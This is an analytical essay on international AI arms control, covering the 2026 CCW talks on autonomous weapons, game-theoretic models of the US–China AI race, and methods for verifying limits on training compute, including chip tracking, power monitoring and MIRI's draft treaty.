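Russia's target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The conditions would not have silenced that criticism, because all 27 EU members are parties to the CCW and can speak for themselves. They would also have restricted the Red Cross and campaign groups. Ireland said the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected to them, so it was not simply working with Russia.

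On the Monday, Russia blocked the conference's agenda over the same issue. The president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, suspended proceedings before noon for informal talks, and six hours later he was still looking for a solution. Russia's representative assured him of "the full, positive and constructive support of the Russian Federation". Diplomats said the dispute forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

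Some campaigners thought Russia wanted to escape criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. But Russia had been willing to stop work on landmines over the same complaint at earlier meetings, which suggests a broader motive. The dispute used up time that only the majority needed.

The episode also shows that the CCW's consensus rule applies even to procedure, so a single state can stop the others from opening the discussion. Many other international bodies can settle procedural disputes by majority vote.

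### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the CCW negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The Vienna Convention's default for treaty conferences is a two-thirds majority, which would have been 86 votes if all 128 parties had voted.

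Because the CCW works by consensus, the supporters had to bargain with the states that opposed them. The drafts, as reconstructed from Løvold's account, lost something at nearly every stage.

| Stage | What states would do | What the draft had lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a legally binding protocol | |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" | Agreement on the operative words |
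| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | New rules, except "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | The certainty of a protocol |
| Later that night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The presumption of a protocol |
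| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions |

The Friday draft confused many delegates because the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols attached, and nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" would be. Its supporters dropped the word "framework", and by two in the morning the text no longer promised a protocol. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The others removed both terms, and the conference ended after four.

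Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind. This is hearsay, and the claim may have been a bargaining tactic. If it was true, no wording that included "negotiate" could have succeeded that night, and the supporters made concessions to a delegation that had no authority to reciprocate.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one because states are now to work on the instrument itself, not only on elements of one, with a target date of 2028. "Elaborate" can also mean more than discussion. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The result was a binding treaty, which Russia signed in 2025, so Russia is evidently willing to use the word for a treaty it wants.

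The cybercrime committee's mandate specified a convention, but the CCW's new mandate leaves the legal status of the instrument open. A political declaration or a protocol would satisfy it. The parties would have to adopt either by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

This explains why participants described the same text so differently. Thöni called it a "concrete result". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). One diplomat told Reuters that military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility". Løvold concluded that states serious about legal limits would have to seek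 them outside the CCW.

### What each side wanted

The accounts agree that Russia was the main obstacle in the final hours. Reuters wrote that Russian opposition had weakened the outcome, and the Associated Press reported complaints of obstruction "largely by Russia". They differ on who else was to blame. Løvold's headline names both the United States and Russia, and he describes both as gradually weakening the text, but every objection he reports from the last night came from Russia.

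The United States did oppose a protocol. According to AFP, it proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a summary on the news aggregator Head Topics, mentions only that Washington wanted negotiations to last five years, which makes the American position sound like a slower route to a treaty. AFP's version is more specific and fits the American votes at the UN. If it is right, the United States would accept talks and a text, as long as the text created no legal duty. The final mandate allows a non-binding text, though on a shorter timetable than Washington requested.

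Reuters named Israel, along with the United States and Russia, among the large arms producers that opposed binding rules, and Israel had voted against the October resolution. The reports don't describe any specific change that Israel demanded in Geneva. It may not have needed to demand one, because under the consensus rule a state can rely on others to block a text it opposes.

Neither the news agencies nor Løvold names China among the states that blocked a protocol or reports that it fought for one, though it has called for one since 2016. China may have been ready to accept negotiations but seen no point in quarrelling with Russia, or it may have been glad that it did not have to decide because Russia objected. Its abstention in October makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, because a state that wanted negotiations could have voted for them without losing anything.

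European states agreed that the EU should be free to speak, but not on how hard to press for a treaty. Austria, Belgium and Ireland sponsored the proposal for a binding protocol. France sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, according to a Head Topics summary. No other source reports the French initiative, though Friday night's drafts contained a very similar formula. A mixture could put firm prohibitions in a protocol and leave technical standards to guidelines that states could revise more easily, but in Geneva it mainly served as a weaker alternative to a protocol.

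### The three-power declaration

On 19 November, during the Geneva conference, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a short joint "Declaration toward Peace" from Shenzhen that did not mention AI. In its passage on international courts, they called for respect for the immunity of state officials. Lotz (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that this was a rebuke to the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin. The leaders also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

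The nuclear passage could naturally have included a line on AI. In it, the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without a timetable. The United States and China had already agreed in Lima that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Adding Russia to that commitment would have taken one sentence and limited none of the three arsenals. It is not known whether anyone proposed it.

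When Trump spoke of AI guardrails after the summit, he mentioned only Xi, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. In Geneva, Russian and American delegates kept resisting a protocol for two more nights.

Putin told a news conference after the summit that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions. He was describing a non-binding commitment accurately, and an American or Chinese official could have said the same about the Lima statement. The remark shows that he was comfortable signing a modest, non-binding text, but it is weak evidence of how Russia regards its promises in general or how it would treat an agreement it had ratified.

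## Why do rival powers find it hard to limit AI?

The United States, China and Russia have all turned down limits on AI, but this doesn't prove that any of them wants a conflict. States can fail to agree on a slower and safer competition even when each would prefer one. The political scientist John Herz called this problem the security dilemma in 1950. No higher authority protects states, so each arms for its own safety. Its neighbours can't be sure that the weapons are only for defence, so they arm as well, and all end up poorer and no safer.

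Suppose the Pentagon develops an AI system that finds flaws in software, intending to use it to repair American networks. The same system could find flaws in Chinese networks. Chinese planners can see what it is capable of but not how the Pentagon intends to use it, so the cautious course is to build their own. American planners will then cite the Chinese system as proof that they were right to build theirs. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that this security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The flaw-finding system meets the second condition, but whether AI will on balance make attack easier than defence is still unknown.

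### Two pictures of the race

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back on advanced AI or to race. In each cell below, the first number is the result for the United States and the second is the result for China. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
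| **United States races** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 4, although each would get 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not change this, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it fully trusted the other to keep it.

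Now suppose that either country, by racing, could build an AI system that nobody can control, and that the expected damage is 3 points to each country, whoever builds it. Both countries' scores therefore fall by 3 in every outcome except the one where both hold back.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

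The United States now does better by holding back if China does too (a payoff of 6 rather than 5), but it still does better by racing if China races (1 rather than 0). This is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each is tempted to chase a hare. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

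In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back. If the United States believes that China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 6*p* on average and racing is worth 4*p* + 1, so it should hold back if *p* is more than one half. A greater danger lowers this threshold. If the expected cost is *c* points, where *c* is more than 2, the threshold is 1/(*c* − 1), so at a cost of 6 it falls to one in five. If the cost is below 2, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States does better by racing however confident it is that China will hold back.

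People who disagree about AI treaties often disagree about which payoff table is right. Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen summit that "whoever wins SI wins," as Frudd reported, and Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Both remarks describe a prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize. Researchers who expect an uncontrolled system to harm its builder as much as anyone else describe a stag hunt, where a treaty mainly serves to reassure each side that the other will hold back too.

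Each side also has to believe that the other shares its view. If Washington saw a stag hunt but thought Beijing saw a prisoner's dilemma, it would expect Beijing to race, and would race too. Even non-binding statements of a shared danger, such as the Bletchley Declaration, therefore have some value. But acknowledging a danger doesn't commit a government to act, and neither government has slowed its own companies much because of it.

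The tables simplify a great deal. Real governments choose repeatedly, so fear of later retaliation can support restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments also don't fully control the race, since American companies compete with one another as well as with China. And a state often can't tell whether its rival is holding back.

### The price of letting inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state can show it is complying with an agreement by letting the other side monitor it. If the monitoring is good enough, the other side will spot any cheating and respond, so neither has to trust the other. Fear of secret cheating therefore doesn't fully explain the shortage of agreements. But access good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that would be useful in a war.

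Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, a secret programme costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the first state will keep the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here *S* is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and *G* is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons, compared with getting caught. The left side is the cheater's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. The faster a secret programme could succeed, and the more its success would be worth, the better detection has to be.

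This sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, beyond which the inspecting state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its forces than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could therefore always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

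Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspectors, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. They reached no such deal on armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. The British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might reveal that some of its stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level".

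The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce this problem. The United States first proposed anytime, anywhere inspections, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own plants. The final arrangements were narrower. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

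AI seems to raise the minimum and lower the maximum. The minimum rises because a company can train a large model in months, and because *G* is enormous if the winner takes everything, as some leaders say. The maximum falls because an inspector who could check what a data centre was computing might also see a company's training methods, or the work of an intelligence agency that rents the same machines. The inspector might even copy the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, and so take the model itself, which a Soviet inspector could not do with an American missile. A device that reported only whether a training run broke the rules, like the missile sensor at the factory gate, would help a great deal if engineers could build one that both governments trusted.

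### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 kinds of armament technology by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

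| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

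They call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". Its one agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

A technology can become harder to limit as it develops. In 1967 states banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials were confident they could spot one. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the two countries failed three times to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons.

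Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone too, because the difference between military and civilian systems will be hidden in the software and because armies and economies will both use AI everywhere. This is an extrapolation, since AI is not among their 24 cases. They also deliberately left out technologies that only improve other weapons, because including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is.

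The prediction is convincing for autonomous weapons because the same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. An army would have to reveal that software's code to prove which the drone does, and the code could help an enemy jam or deceive it.

For frontier models the case is weaker, because a cap on training compute would cover every large training run, so inspectors would not have to tell military models from commercial ones. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to work out which were for the army. Such broad limits harm the civilian economy. A compute cap would be far less drastic than a ban on motor vehicles, but it would still hold back commercial AI. According to Frudd, Trump said after the summit that he was open to reasonable regulations but "not if it's going to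 destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate how they use AI than what AI they possess. Others could then judge compliance by the effects, although only after the damage was done. Some violations would be easier to detect than others. An attack on a power grid leaves evidence, even if investigators struggle to identify the attacker. The Shenzhen understanding also governs use, but no one can tell from a destroyed tank whether a person approved the strike.

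### What the Cold War had

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), even though they were bitter rivals. The Cuban missile crisis ten years earlier had given both governments a strong reason to reduce the danger of nuclear war. The crisis was not enough by itself to produce a deal, since an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, only two years after it.

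By 1972, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States, so neither side would be signing away a large lead or accepting permanent inferiority. Each could also now count the other's missiles without entering its territory. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on Soviet missiles becoming easier to tell apart from space rockets. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and similar launch pads. They no longer looked alike once the Soviet Union put its missiles in underground silos. If this account is right, better sensors alone will not make AI limits checkable, because there also has to be a visible difference for them to detect.

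The conditions today are worse in most respects:

- Parity: the United States has several times as much computing power for AI as China, and Russia is far behind both.
- Countable weapons: governments could count chips and data centres, but anyone with a model's weights can copy it without limit.
- Satellites: they can photograph a data centre and its power supply, but not the program that is running inside.
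- A crisis survived: no AI accident has brought two governments close to war. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was alarming, but it began as one American company's failed test.

The nuclear treaties have also weakened. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that several had collapsed before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must be open in principle to a deal before its technical design can matter.

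Politics can also change faster than technology. Soviet leaders accepted missile inspections in the 1980s after deciding that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), new leaders and other domestic upheavals can make arms control possible between enemies. The obstacles to an AI agreement may therefore change under a new US president or Chinese leader, even if the technology is no easier to inspect.

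### What each power stands to gain

The United States is ahead in AI and wants to stay there. On 19 November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. In terms of the tables, he rates the shared danger too low for restraint to be worthwhile.

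Trump was less opposed to dealing with Xi directly. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" when the two met that day. He seems to object mainly to global bodies and to anything that would make American companies lose their lead. A loose understanding between the two presidents would not involve a global body or threaten that lead.

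Washington can also deny China the means to race instead of asking it for restraint. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed on 15 November. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

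To Beijing, these measures look like an attempt to keep China weak, which gives it more reason to make its own chips. Bessent himself said Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy because China was building its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind.

China's interest in a limit depends on how negotiators write it. Suppose the largest American training run uses 100 units of computing power and the largest Chinese one uses 20. A common ceiling of 100 would let China catch up while the United States stayed at 100, whereas a freeze at present levels would hold China at 20. China could gain a lot from the ceiling but would have reason to fear the freeze. The United States would probably prefer the freeze, and even perfect inspections would not settle that disagreement.

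The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Chinese leaders who see their country as a rising power would be unlikely to accept a similar ratio for AI, at least not permanently.

Russia has little frontier AI, so a cap on training compute would barely affect it and would slow its rivals. Limits on autonomous weapons would hurt it much more. Russia has a smaller economy and population than the NATO countries that arm Ukraine, and cheap software that keeps drones on target despite jamming makes up for some of that weakness. Ukraine uses such software for the same reason, and neither army could safely give it up alone. In Geneva, Russian diplomats instead say that existing law is enough, but Russia's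 military need for the software would explain their conduct at least as well.

### Would China sign in order to cheat?

Even in the stag hunt, a state that is certain its rival will race should race too. A claim that China would act in bad faith could therefore defeat the case for a treaty even if everyone accepts that the danger is shared. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make that claim in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They write that China strongly prefers arms control on AI because "Beijing intends to cheat" and because it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down.

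Some critics of an AI treaty argue that American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control. They also accuse China of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the duties. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) added in an August paper that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process.

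If the United States and China signed a treaty with no verification, the United States would probably find it harder to cheat unnoticed. It has independent courts and a free press, and employees of its AI companies often speak out. The Chinese government can suppress most of this. Coe and Vaynman likewise expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, and found that the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union.

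But this shows that China would have an opportunity to cheat, not that it plans to. Dodge and Hochberg cite no source for their sentence about Beijing's intentions, and they offer no Chinese document or official statement to support it. They describe a spying campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model against about thirty targets. The campaign is evidence of hostile conduct, but it broke no agreement on AI. Their second reason is not evidence of bad faith, because states often use arms control to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) shows this from President Richard Nixon's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

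The historical comparisons are also weaker than they look. The victors imposed the Treaty of Versailles on Germany, so Germany's violations don't show that a state would seek a treaty in order to break it. According to Coe and Vaynman, British and French officials believed the inspections in Germany worked while they lasted. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to act. That is a good reason to worry about enforcement, but does not show that cheating would go undetected.

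China also does not seem eager for arms control. It has refused or abstained on non-binding texts at the military summits and the UN. In nuclear weapons, where it is also behind, Vaynman and Volpe observe that it has seemed unwilling to consider limits until it catches up. This looks more like a state avoiding constraints than one hoping to break them in secret, which should be pressing for a treaty and signing whatever it can. China's proposal for autonomous weapons supports this reading, because it is so narrow that China would hardly need to cheat on it.

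Dodge and Hochberg argue against verification on grounds that apply whatever China intends. They say the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. (They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing this passage and that they edited it.) This is a good argument against limits on use, but a less good one against limits on chips or training compute. They propose denying China the hardware instead, which also requires someone to find out where the chips are. They concede that current controls leak, and cite three men charged in Singapore with misrepresenting the destination of servers.

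If China refused a treaty with inspections, its refusal would prove little about whether it meant to cheat. Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, Coe and Vaynman note, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. It still kept inspectors out of presidential palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him, which American officials took as a sign that he was hiding weapons. But Washington was also helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear inspectors even with no weapons to find. China could likewise refuse to open its data centres because it was cheating, or because it believed that the inspectors would be spies.

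## Could a violation be detected?

If the United States and China did let inspectors into their data centres, the inspectors' ability to prove a violation would depend on what the agreement prohibited. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town uses, so a secret training run leaves traces that outsiders can look for. But an illegal autonomous weapon may differ from a legal one only by a software setting. A limit on training is therefore much easier to check than a limit on weapons, at least while training needs so much hardware.

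### How large a secret training run would be

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and one party decides to cheat. Its run would take

time = *C* ÷ (*N* × *r*)

where *C* is the total number of calculations, *N* is the number of chips and *r* is the number of useful calculations each chip performs per second. Researchers usually measure computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations per second in a number format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that *r* is 4 × 10¹⁴, about 40% of that peak. With 100,000 chips, the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 1,000 chips it takes about eight years, and the model would be obsolete long before training ended.

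An H100 draws 700 watts, or about a kilowatt with its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The site with 100,000 chips therefore needs about 100 megawatts and the site with 1,000 chips about 1 megawatt. Each run uses roughly 70 gigawatt-hours in total, but only the fast one needs a large power connection. To finish within a year, the cheater would need about 8,000 chips and 8 megawatts.

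Better algorithms weaken this reasoning, because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, published the most detailed draft of a treaty to limit training. The paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years.

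| H100 chips | Power | Time to train with 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to train an equally capable model three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9½ months | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 3½ months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 3 years |

The last column assumes that the trend continues and that chips don't improve. Chips do improve, so the same work would need even fewer of them and less power. A treaty could lower its limit every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites.

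A state could also split a run among many sites. A hundred buildings with 1,000 chips each could in principle complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month, and each would draw only 1 megawatt. Today's training methods need very fast connections between chips, so a dispersed run would be slower, but researchers are developing methods that need less communication. The state would still need 100,000 chips that nobody had counted, so dispersal would do more to hide the run from satellites than from an audit of chip sales.

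### Where the evidence would come from

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by what the suspected state has to allow. A rival can use satellites, informers and energy data without that state's permission. It needs permission to inspect a site, and an agreement on the hardware itself before it can rely on checks inside the chips.

| Evidence | What it can show | How intrusive it is | Does it exist today? |
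|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Moderately: exposes customers and factory output | Companies hold records, but there is no international register |
| Satellite images | Where the large data centres are | Hardly: needs no access | Yes |
| Electricity data | Which sites draw heavy, constant power | Slightly: needs the help of power companies | Yes, within countries |
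| Site inspections | Whether the declared chips are there, or are switched off | Very: foreigners enter the building | Only in treaties on other subjects |
| Checks built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | Moderately: needs no visitor, but both sides must trust the chip | Mostly proposals |
| Examination of workloads | Whether a site is training a model, and whether it ran what it declared | Very, unless the method hides code and data | Designs and early tests |
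| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything an insider knows | Very, for the employees | Yes, but not for an AI treaty |

Counting new chips would be fairly easy because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced chips, three firms make nearly all of the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Monitors at a few factories could track almost every new chip to its buyer.

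Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Starting from that count, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect in *How to Catch a GPU* that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as the 29-day run needs. MIRI's draft estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China. China also makes its own AI chips, and outsiders could count those only by getting access to Chinese factories or trusting Chinese records.

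Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of the heat they give off. A site with 10,000 H100s has to get rid of about 10 megawatts, which takes cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten base their cut-off on this single study and note that intelligence agencies may do better. These figures also assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they say hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

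Electricity data can narrow the search for large data centres. A 2023 estimate put the number above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, few enough for an inspectorate to visit, though the estimate probably missed some in China. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy, constant power, so an unexplained load would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove cheating. Smaller data centres are harder to pick out, because there are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, among millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much power.

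An inspector who gets inside a building can tell whether it is a data centre, because rows of servers are hard to mistake for anything else. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet. An inspector can also confirm that chips are switched off, but can't tell by looking whether running chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

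Checks built into the chips could detect a violation without an inspector's visit. H100s already count the operations they perform, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, and whoever controls the chip's basic software can tamper with them. A meter that could resist a hostile owner is much further off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and concludes that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. China and the United States would also each have to believe that the other's chips contained no back door.

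Inspectors could instead attach instruments outside the chips. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter on a data centre's supply. It detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did nothing to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the best evasion strategy they found, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a day, and in small-scale experiments that strategy roughly doubled to quadrupled the computing needed for training. These results come from a mathematical model, not a real data centre. Other computing with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

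A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computing a site has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers tested an older Nvidia chip, the A100. In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. Strict conditions, such as letting the inspector rerun the declared work, reduced the possible hidden share to about 6%. A meter could therefore flag training in a building that should have none, but it could not by itself show that a permitted run had stayed below a FLOP limit.

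Rerunning jobs is the most direct way to check what a known site has done. The operator declares each job, and inspectors repeat a sample to see whether they get the same results. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a version that engineers could fit to existing data centres. Devices would record the traffic between machines, each side would repeat the work on computers it trusts, and the two sides would compare results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for such a recording device. It does not cover undeclared sites, and even perfect records from every declared site would reveal nothing about them.

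Insiders might reveal a secret site. Building one takes engineers, electricians and suppliers, and training a frontier model takes experienced researchers. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 such researchers worldwide. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes close to ready because they need no new technology. Their success would depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. The programmes would probably work better in the United States, which is more open than China or Russia. MIRI's draft offers asylum to informers and their families, but they would first have to leave their country.

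### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft puts most of these methods into one treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council. Other states could join, and the council could later admit some of them. The draft doesn't give Russia a seat on the council at the start.

It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, after a technical body had reviewed the code and data. Further training of existing models could not exceed 10²³. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

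The low limit makes cheating harder to catch. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days and 100,000 reach it in about seven hours. The draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself and, if the council orders an inspection, another 24 hours to open the site, so the run could be over before inspectors get in. The draft therefore concentrates on finding groups of chips before anyone can misuse them. Any group with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. MIRI calculates that 16 of these chips would need two years to reach the limit, assuming each does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴, they would need five years.

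States would have 120 days to find and register these groups, would update the register at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inside the facilities, the draft relies on inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared work. If these checks could not show that the chips were complying, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This rule is technically the safest part of the design because it doesn't depend on unproven instruments, but it could be very expensive for the owners.

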